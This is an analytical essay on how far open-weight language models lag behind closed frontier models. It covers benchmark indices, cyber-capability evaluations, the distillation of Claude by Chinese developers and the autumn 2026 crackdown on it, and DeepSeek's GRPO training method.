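Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats near-ties. ECI scores are uncertain because each model has taken only some of the tests. To allow for this, Epoch uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of results at random from the existing ones and recalculates every model's score. If the open model outscores the closed one in at least 5% of the sets, Epoch considers it to have plausibly caught up. An open model can meet this standard even if it is probably worse than the closed model. The score gap, however, is the difference between the two models' best estimates. When Epoch required the open model's estimate to be strictly higher than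 the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six, which is about what 8 points should give.

The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on the rule for comparing scores. Epoch estimated its score at 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Going by those estimates alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its confidence interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of about 154 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. If we count that as a tie, K2.6 was only two and a half months behind, because newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI overtook GPT-5.2 on 5 February 2026.

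The conversion between points and months isn't constant either. Epoch compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In October it had compared a 7-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. Older scores also change as Epoch gathers more results and revises its method. It put o3 at about 144 in its October table and about 147 in its May one, while GPT-5 stayed at about 150, so the difference between the two models fell from six points to three.

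Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on the same index on 1 September 2026, a few weeks after Moonshot published K3, and says the gap "resets every release cycle". It also estimated the lag in months using work by METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's fit, the best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, which makes the lag about 4.4 months. Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months in the same fit, so they would overtake closed models in less than a year if both trends continued. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and it would be unwise to base that forecast on it.

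### Catching up era by era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single long trend and divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic). They use different tests for each era because, they argue, a benchmark stops being useful once developers have improved on it so much that most good models score near the top. Within an era, they scale the scores on each test so that the best result is 100, then average the tests with equal weight. They then measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of that era.

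Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as moving in cycles. A frontier laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. In the early scaling era, Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap in July 2024. The reasoning era began when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

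The trend rests on only three eras and depends on where each one starts. If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, much less than a halving. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, but they start the era with Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in use.

The first era has a worse problem, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was not the best closed model of its time. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In Epoch's October analysis, an open model matched GPT-4 by about May 2024, two months before one matched the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in SemiAnalysis's analysis. SemiAnalysis tested only a few models from each era, so it may have left out an open model that matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. If so, the early scaling era was shorter than its analysis suggests, and the halving is less impressive.

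This way of timing also measures the distance to a model that the leaders may have already surpassed. By the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had released o3. The SemiAnalysis figure is better for estimating how quickly other developers copy a new kind of model, and Epoch's is better for estimating how far they typically trail the leaders.

### Hacking, furniture and expert work

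A general index averages many skills, and open models do better at some than at others. Hacking is the skill that matters most to people worried about misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports results on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were suitable for someone like a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

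AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of similar age that was never at the frontier in hacking. AISI gives these results less weight than those from short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. From both kinds of test, it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025.

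*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports results from a version of Epoch's index made up of cyber tests. GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the long end of AISI's range, but the tests and method are different, so it doesn't show that the gap had widened since July.

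A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". One reason is that in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jumps, which doesn't show how long open models would take to match the newer ones.

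This limitation applies to every estimate that starts from an open model and looks back. Such estimates measure how long ago the frontier was at the level open models have now reached, but they don't show when an open model will match today's frontier.

The lag varies with the skill tested and the standard used. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. RedMonk, the firm behind the @IT article, judged that closed models became good enough for real work in November 2025 and open ones in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

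The K3 results that Mozilla summarizes are even more uneven. K3 entered a public ranking for building web pages in first place and was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of terminal work. On expert office work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla adds that most of these results came from the vendors themselves.

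### What pushes the estimates up or down

Developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it much better at the work the test is supposed to measure. This doesn't require cheating, because a developer can create training exercises that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark, as Cloutier and colleagues note. Every developer has a reason to do this, but Epoch thinks open developers do it more, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret.

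Across 17 benchmarks with results for both open and closed models, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. On a sceptical reading, a four-month lag on public tests is really a lag of eight months or more.

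Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their set of tests, but that staff at their own firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute the preference partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Raschka's index puts K3 three months behind the closed frontier.

But private tests may exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own servers and run the model through another hosting company. That company can set the model up slightly wrong, and the error may be hard to notice if it lowers the score by only a few points. AISI did not use the developers' own services to test open models. It thought it had probably underestimated them slightly, though the reason it gave was that it hadn't tried special techniques to get the best out of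 them.

Some closed developers may also have an advantage on tests that are supposed to be private. For example, OpenAI has had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If that helped its models reach a given score earlier, the measured lag on that test is too long. The real lag on unfamiliar problems is probably between the public and private figures, but nobody can say where.

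Missing data can also make the measured lag too long. Epoch can score a model only after enough people have tested it, and in October 2025 it couldn't yet score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, a Chinese model. It expected both to be better than the best open model it had scored and warned that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large.

Unreleased closed models, on the other hand, make the lag look too short. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They also calculate that, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Open developers also take time to release what they have trained, so the proper correction to Epoch's four-month lag is the difference between the closed and open developers' delays. Adding the full 114 days, which would bring the lag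 to almost eight months, would be wrong. For most models, outsiders don't know either delay.

### Two worlds with the same lag

Even if all of these problems disappeared and everyone agreed that open models trail by exactly four months, we wouldn't know whether open releases speed up the frontier.

Two hypothetical worlds show why. In both, the best closed model scores 150 today, and the top closed score rises by 15 points a year. Every open model scores what the best closed model scored four months earlier. Four months of progress is 5 points, so the best open model is always 5 points behind.

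In the first world, open releases have no effect on the frontier, and the closed companies would have advanced by 15 points a year even without them. In the second world, open releases help, perhaps because the leading companies use methods from the papers or work harder because of the competition. Without open releases, their models would have improved by only 12 points a year.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
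|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, both worlds | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| Best open model, both worlds | 145 | 160 | 175 |
| Closed frontier without open releases, first world | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| Closed frontier without open releases, second world | 150 | 162 | 174 |

The releases matter a great deal in the second world, where the closed companies reach 180 in two years instead of the two and a half they would have needed without the releases. Anyone worried about how much time remains to make AI safe would want to know about that half year.

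But Epoch, Raschka and everyone else can observe only the first two rows, which are the same in both worlds. They would get the same answers in either world whether they measured the lag, the score gap or how fast the closed frontier rises. The worlds differ only in what would have happened without the releases. We could add a third world for Dean Ball's argument, with the same first two rows, in which the frontier would have risen by 18 points a year if free competitors hadn't deterred investors.

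A stable lag, such as Lambert's steady six months, is good evidence that open models follow closed ones, perhaps with the help of distillation. It doesn't show whether open models also speed up or slow down the leaders, so it isn't good evidence that the leaders gain little from them.

A change in the lag wouldn't show whether open releases speed up frontier progress either, because the lag can shrink when open developers speed up or when the leader slows down. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, probably because open developers sped up, since closed models were improving quickly at the time. But that doesn't explain why closed models were improving quickly.

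The lag might move in the opposite direction to the one people expect, widening when open models speed up the frontier and narrowing when they slow it down. Suppose a strong open model frightens OpenAI into spending more on its next training run, and OpenAI pulls ahead. Someone who holds the spread view might cite the wider gap as proof that open models don't matter to the leader, even though an open model caused the leader to speed up. Now suppose Ball is right that free models reduce the money available for training. The leader slows down, open developers catch up, and the narrower gap alarms people who fear a race, although the frontier is moving more slowly than it would have without free models.

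The lag is still worth measuring because it shows how quickly a capability spreads from its first appearance to a model the public can download. Epoch found in August 2025 that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag also limits how long a leading developer could pause before its followers caught up.

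### Evidence that would tell the worlds apart

If an open model took a clear lead, closed companies could distil it or build on it directly to gain a capability they lacked. This has come close to happening. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024, and K3 took first place in one narrow area, web pages. But a lead would have to hold up on private tests to be convincing, since K3 beat Fable 5 on one set of benchmarks and trailed by three months on another.

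Even a clear lead by an open model wouldn't show whether openness itself speeds up progress. If Moonshot trained the world's best model, the frontier would rise by the same amount that day whether the company published the weights or sold access only through an API. To tell, we'd have to see whether other companies used the weights or the accompanying report to go further.

An advance at a closed company that someone could trace to an open release would be more direct evidence, but timing alone can't establish that link. OpenAI released o1-preview seven weeks after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, but Cloutier and colleagues point to earlier signs of the work inside OpenAI, including a paper on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning and the hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. They also say that every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models think for longer.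 OpenAI may well have learned from some of that research, but it didn't need anybody's weights to do so.

To trace a frontier advance to an open release, we'd want a specific method that first appeared with an open model, evidence that a frontier company adopted it, and some reason to think the company wouldn't have found it on its own at about the same time. The last is the hardest to show, because several laboratories often work on the same idea at once. Closed companies also publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders will probably miss some real cases.

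The nearest thing to an experiment would be a halt to open releases. If the frontier then slowed from 15 points a year to 12, and nothing else had changed, that would be strong evidence for the second world. One developer, Meta, has already switched from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, but Chinese developers kept publishing open models, so the other laboratories never had to do without them. Only something like an international ban would remove most open models at once.

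The result would also take a long time to see. After a year without open releases, the frontier in the second world would be 3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Epoch's confidence interval for a single strong model, GPT-5.5, runs from 155 to 166. Comparisons between models are more precise because the models share some errors, but a 3-point difference would still be hard to detect.

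## Distillation and the direction in which capability flows

On the spread view, open developers stay close behind by learning from closed models, and the leaders gain little in return. Distillation is the most direct way for one model's abilities to pass to another, so it matters who distils from whom and how much the distiller gains.

### How one model learns from another

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one and repeating. After "The capital of Australia is", a strong model (the teacher) might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while a weaker one (the student) might give them 60%, 30% and 10%.

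Originally, distillation meant training the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces this meaning to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. If the teacher gives word i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where the sum runs over all possible words. In the Australian example the loss is 0.60. It reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

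As Interconnects points out, a rival can't do this with a closed model, because the API doesn't provide the full set of probabilities. People now use "distillation" to mean training on the text that the teacher writes. The rival sends in questions, saves the answers and trains the student to predict each word. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student's loss on that word is −log 0.6, or 0.51. Over many answers the average loss comes to the same L as before, because the teacher writes "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" about once in twelve. But each answer contains less information than the full set of probabilities, and "Melbourne" would appear only once in fifty answers, so the rival needs a lot of them.

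The same procedure works for skills. If the teacher writes out its reasoning before it answers, the student can learn to reason in similar steps, so written reasoning is especially valuable to a rival. According to Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

A developer without a teacher model can train the behaviour through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This takes a lot of compute when successes are rare. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts for each success it can learn from, whereas a teacher that solves half of these problems supplies a correct solution about every two attempts.

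A teacher model doesn't make RL unnecessary, though. Interconnects explains that most of the computing in RL goes into generating attempts, which the student has to generate itself. The teacher's answers can help the student succeed often enough for RL to work. Even *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), which is sceptical about the importance of distillation, says that frontier outputs are an efficient way to "cold-start" a model's reasoning. Since the best models now depend heavily on RL, Lambert expected in February that distillation would matter less over time.

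### What a student can and can't gain

Imitation alone can't be expected to take a student past its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student predicts exactly what the teacher would. A small student won't even match its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and of several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from it. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and active parameters are those the model uses for each word.

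| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but scored almost two thirds lower than the teacher on AIME, so MATH alone would overstate how much of the teacher's ability it kept. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of capabilities. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

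A student can still end up better than its teacher, because its developer can do more than imitate. The developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, so that a teacher that solves 60% of the problems provides only correct solutions. It can also take different skills from different teachers and then run its own RL. Interconnects disputes the claim that Chinese models could never pass American ones by distillation. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. I don't think the two cases are very similar, since Anthropic had full access to its own teacher, including versions that weren't on sale, while Moonshot or Zhipu could learn only from what Anthropic chose to sell.

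The White House took the opposite view in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, which said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true until a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. In AISI's July tests, the next version, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models four months older, so any advantage GLM-5.1 had was probably confined to some tasks.

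The teacher model's answers don't directly reveal its architecture or how it was trained, and Epoch notes that the student's developer still has to build its own RL systems. A company can also keep its strongest model off the market. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

### From closed models to open ones

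The best-documented flow runs from Anthropic's Claude to Chinese developers, though most of the documentation comes from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report gave much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
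|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, which Reuters rounded to nearly 200 million. An exchange is one request and the response to it. Interconnects guessed that an exchange in the February campaigns might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that rate, 190 million exchanges would contain 2 to 5 trillion tokens. Epoch says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and one stage of training for Olmo 3, a fully open model, used a set of 20 billion.

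The Chinese developers therefore had plenty of text, if Anthropic is right, but much of it wasn't straightforward training material. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of one batch of 3 million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Zhipu and Xiaomi both had Claude grade the work of other models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept copies for training. Alibaba had Claude help build its training systems, which may have been as useful as distillation but isn't the same thing. Even good answers don't always help, since researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, according to Interconnects.

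Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. Its counts also depend on how thoroughly it searches. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two senators Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The September figure, for an overlapping three months, was five times as large. Alibaba's use may well have grown that fast, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it.

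A developer can distil from Claude whether or not it publishes its own model. Epoch notes that Alibaba, the heaviest user in the table, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, it would have just as much to gain from Claude's answers. A rule against open weights would therefore not stop distillation. After a crackdown on distillation, companies could still publish any models they were able to train.

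### The argument over Kimi K3

The most prominent accusation came on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). He also said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

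Moonshot rejected the suggestion. It told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture.

The dates make the strongest form of the accusation hard to accept. Fable had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could hardly have trained a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in that time, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. Moonshot had been able to use older Claude models for much longer. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's reasoning, but Moonshot sent the vast majority of requests in the report's ten-day sample to Opus. The only attempt involving Fable that the report describes was Zhipu's. The report therefore supports the broader charge that Moonshot trained on Claude, but not what Kratsios said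 about Fable.

Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out the broader charge either, because a new architecture could account for most of K3's improvement even if Moonshot also trained it on some of Claude's answers. K3 ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that K3 was the first model to challenge the idea that Chinese laboratories advance simply by distilling American models. The ranking doesn't settle how much K3 owes to distillation, since a distilled model can outperform the original at one skill, but it would be surprising for a model that owed its ability mainly to five weeks of copying.

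Kratsios also offered a different explanation for K3's strength. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If Kratsios was right about the servers, less of K3's strength would be due to distillation.

### Open models as teachers

Open models make convenient teachers. Anyone can run one on their own machines and see its full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every word, so they can use the original, more informative kind of distillation. A permissive licence also removes the legal risk. Interconnects notes that closed companies have long forbidden customers to use model outputs for "competitive purposes", which once worried academics and small American developers a good deal.

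The Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are an example of open models trained on another open model's output. Olmo 3 is very probably another example. Its developers used millions of hours of computing on a government supercomputer and a cloud service to generate training text, and they could run a model on the supercomputer only if they had its weights.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to start the next stage of training. Sequoia adds that Western laboratories more generally are using Chinese models as teachers as they race to close the gap with the frontier.

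Laboratories trying to close the gap are, by definition, not at the frontier. K2.5 helped Thinking Machines catch up, whatever the company does with Inkling's weights. An open model would speed up the frontier directly only if a company already there learned something from it. The public record is a poor guide to whether this happens, because a leading company would have little reason to disclose that it had learned from a cheaper rival. A closed company can also build a product on an open model's weights without improving its own best model.

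The mathematics of distillation gives some reason to expect little from this flow. If a leader trained its best model to imitate a weaker open model on every task, it would pull its own model towards the weaker one's predictions. The leader would gain only where the open model was better or could do routine work more cheaply. K3's first place in coding shows that an open model can be better in some areas, and a closed company could in principle collect K3's best answers and learn from them. But it could also run more RL on coding or pay programmers for examples. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* describes paying programmers for examples as distilling from humans, and says that Western laboratories already do it.

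Companies may more often use open models for cheap, routine work. Interconnects says that most distillation consists of having a model process and refine existing data, which an open model could do. This probably saves the leading companies little, though, because they have strong models of their own and, according to Interconnects, keep some of them internal to generate training data.

Epoch raises a less direct possibility. Laboratories with little computing have a chance of overtaking the leaders only if they invent better methods, while distillation mainly helps them catch up. But catching up makes it easier to overtake later, because a follower that saves computing by learning from Claude can use it for experiments that might produce something the leaders don't have. An open release extends this saving to every other follower. Such a discovery would speed up the frontier only if the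 leaders weren't about to make it themselves, though, and Epoch thinks the leaders are, if anything, more likely to get there first, because experiments need computing and they have far more of it.

### What distillation is worth in months

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much longer China's lag behind the frontier would be without distillation. Anthropic says, based on its own research, that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it gives no figure. Amodei claims that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier, but doesn't say how far behind China would otherwise be. Interconnects doubts that the effect could easily be expressed as a length of time.

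Epoch comes closest to estimating how much distillation helps, though it measures the saving in computing rather than months. In its comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, distillation reduced the pre-training computing needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Epoch distrusts such large savings on particular benchmarks and looks for evidence across many. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch calls the evidence "patchy" and concludes that distillation might reduce the computing needed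 severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Ten is the number that matters, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A rough calculation shows what savings of this size could mean in time. Suppose the leaders multiply their training computing by four every year, and a follower keeps pace with a tenth as much. If computing were all that counted, the follower would reach each level log 10 / log 4 years after the leaders, or about 20 months. A saving by a factor of s shortens this by log s / log 4 years:

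| Computing saved by distillation | Months gained |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times less | 3.5 |
| 3 times less | 9.5 |
| 6 times less | 15.5 |

Epoch's measured lag of four to six months would then require total savings of about five or six times. That fits Epoch's estimate for distillation alone, but it doesn't show that distillation accounts for all the savings, because the followers also copy published ideas, invent their own and tune their models to public benchmarks. The growth rate of four is an assumption, and so is the tenfold gap in training computing, since Epoch's figure covers everything a company spends on computing. Still, the table shows why sensible people disagree so much. People who think the saving is 1.5 times will see distillation as a modest help, while those who think it is six times will see it as the reason Chinese models are competitive.

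*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* takes the first view, arguing that distillation is far from the main cause of progress at Chinese laboratories and that stopping it would not greatly hamper them. American companies and the US government began to test that claim in the autumn of 2026.

### The crackdown of autumn 2026

According to an analysis from Fudan University, American companies had been coordinating against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic strengthened its automatic detectors when it launched Fable 5 in June, and added further protection with Fable 5.1 in September. Claude now also summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes the text less useful for training. Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and bans those who don't.

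The measures had some effect. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which Zhipu's employees thought had weaker safeguards. A developer that has to distill from an older model will probably produce a somewhat weaker one, so safeguards at one company could lengthen the lag without ending distillation.

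The first reports of a broader slowdown came on 26 November in a Reuters story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't, partly because of increasingly effective safeguards. Another said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so hard to use.

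This is clear evidence that followers depend on the leaders only if nothing else changed when they lost access to the best teacher models. But on 19 November a US Commerce Department rule also took effect. It requires licences to provide Chinese companies with advanced computing power from data centres outside the United States above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

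Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing and prefers overseas providers. One person told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, and that Kimi K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027. Such a delay would be evidence of how much Moonshot's progress depends on chips, but not of how much it depends on Claude's answers.

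The timing helps a little to separate the two causes. GLM-5.5 was due in the same month that the rule took effect, and operators already providing the computing had 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't have done much directly to make Zhipu miss November. But companies may have changed their plans in anticipation of it. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November, so it could have been late regardless of what Anthropic did.

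Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, suggests another way to separate the effects of safeguards and computing limits. He told VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, that safeguards should have the nearer-term effect because developers use other models' outputs in post-training, which turns an existing model into an improved version. Limits on computing should mostly affect pre-training, the enormous first stage of building a new flagship model.

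If Chan is right, the safeguards should have hurt updates to existing models first. Kimi K3.1 Pro was such an update, yet it came out in the autumn with a shorter lag than K3. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but it isn't decisive, because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected in the summer, or on answers from Google's and Meta's models. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 was also an update, and Zhipu claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

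Comparing the companies over time may help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the computing rule. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors. If their updates also fall behind, the safeguards are a more likely cause than the computing rule. So far, the strongest evidence that safeguards have slowed any company is secondhand accounts from one or two people. They may know exactly what went wrong, but people close to a late project also have reason to blame an outside obstacle.

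Even a clean result would measure only how much followers gain from the leaders. Any evidence about the frontier would have to come from what happened next at the closed companies. If Chinese models fell a year behind and the closed frontier kept rising by 15 points a year on Epoch's index, it would be harder to argue that open rivals close behind had been speeding it up. The existing operators' 90 days end on 17 February 2027, and after that any slowdown among the followers will be even harder to attribute to the safeguards.

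## Published methods and outside researchers

Distillation passes on what a model can already do, so the company with the strongest model gains little from it. But a laboratory with a weaker model can still invent a better way to train or run models. DeepSeek has published several such methods, and two of them illustrate what a leader could take from an open release.

### Group relative policy optimization

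Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, but the trainer has to judge how much each success is worth, because a right answer to an easy question teaches the model little. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, estimates this with a second model that predicts how well the first will do. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeekMath* that the second model is typically about as large as the first, so training requires much more memory and computing.

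Their replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers with each other instead:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A checking program or a scoring model gives each answer a reward.
3. The trainer computes each answer's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in answers with a negative one less likely. A cap on each change, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, keep the process stable.

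If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers, which earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 from the mean. The right answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this version of the standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one fewer, as some software does, would give +0.87 and −0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the advantages are.

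If only one of the four answers is right, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, treats the extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias, since it also applies to questions the model nearly always gets right.

Shao and colleagues tried GRPO on a small model with 7 billion parameters. With 64 answers per question, its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The method became famous about a year later, when DeepSeek reported its results for R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason without any examples written by people (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). R1-Zero got 16 attempts at each question, and programs rewarded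 it by checking the final answer and the format. During training, its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Multi-head latent attention

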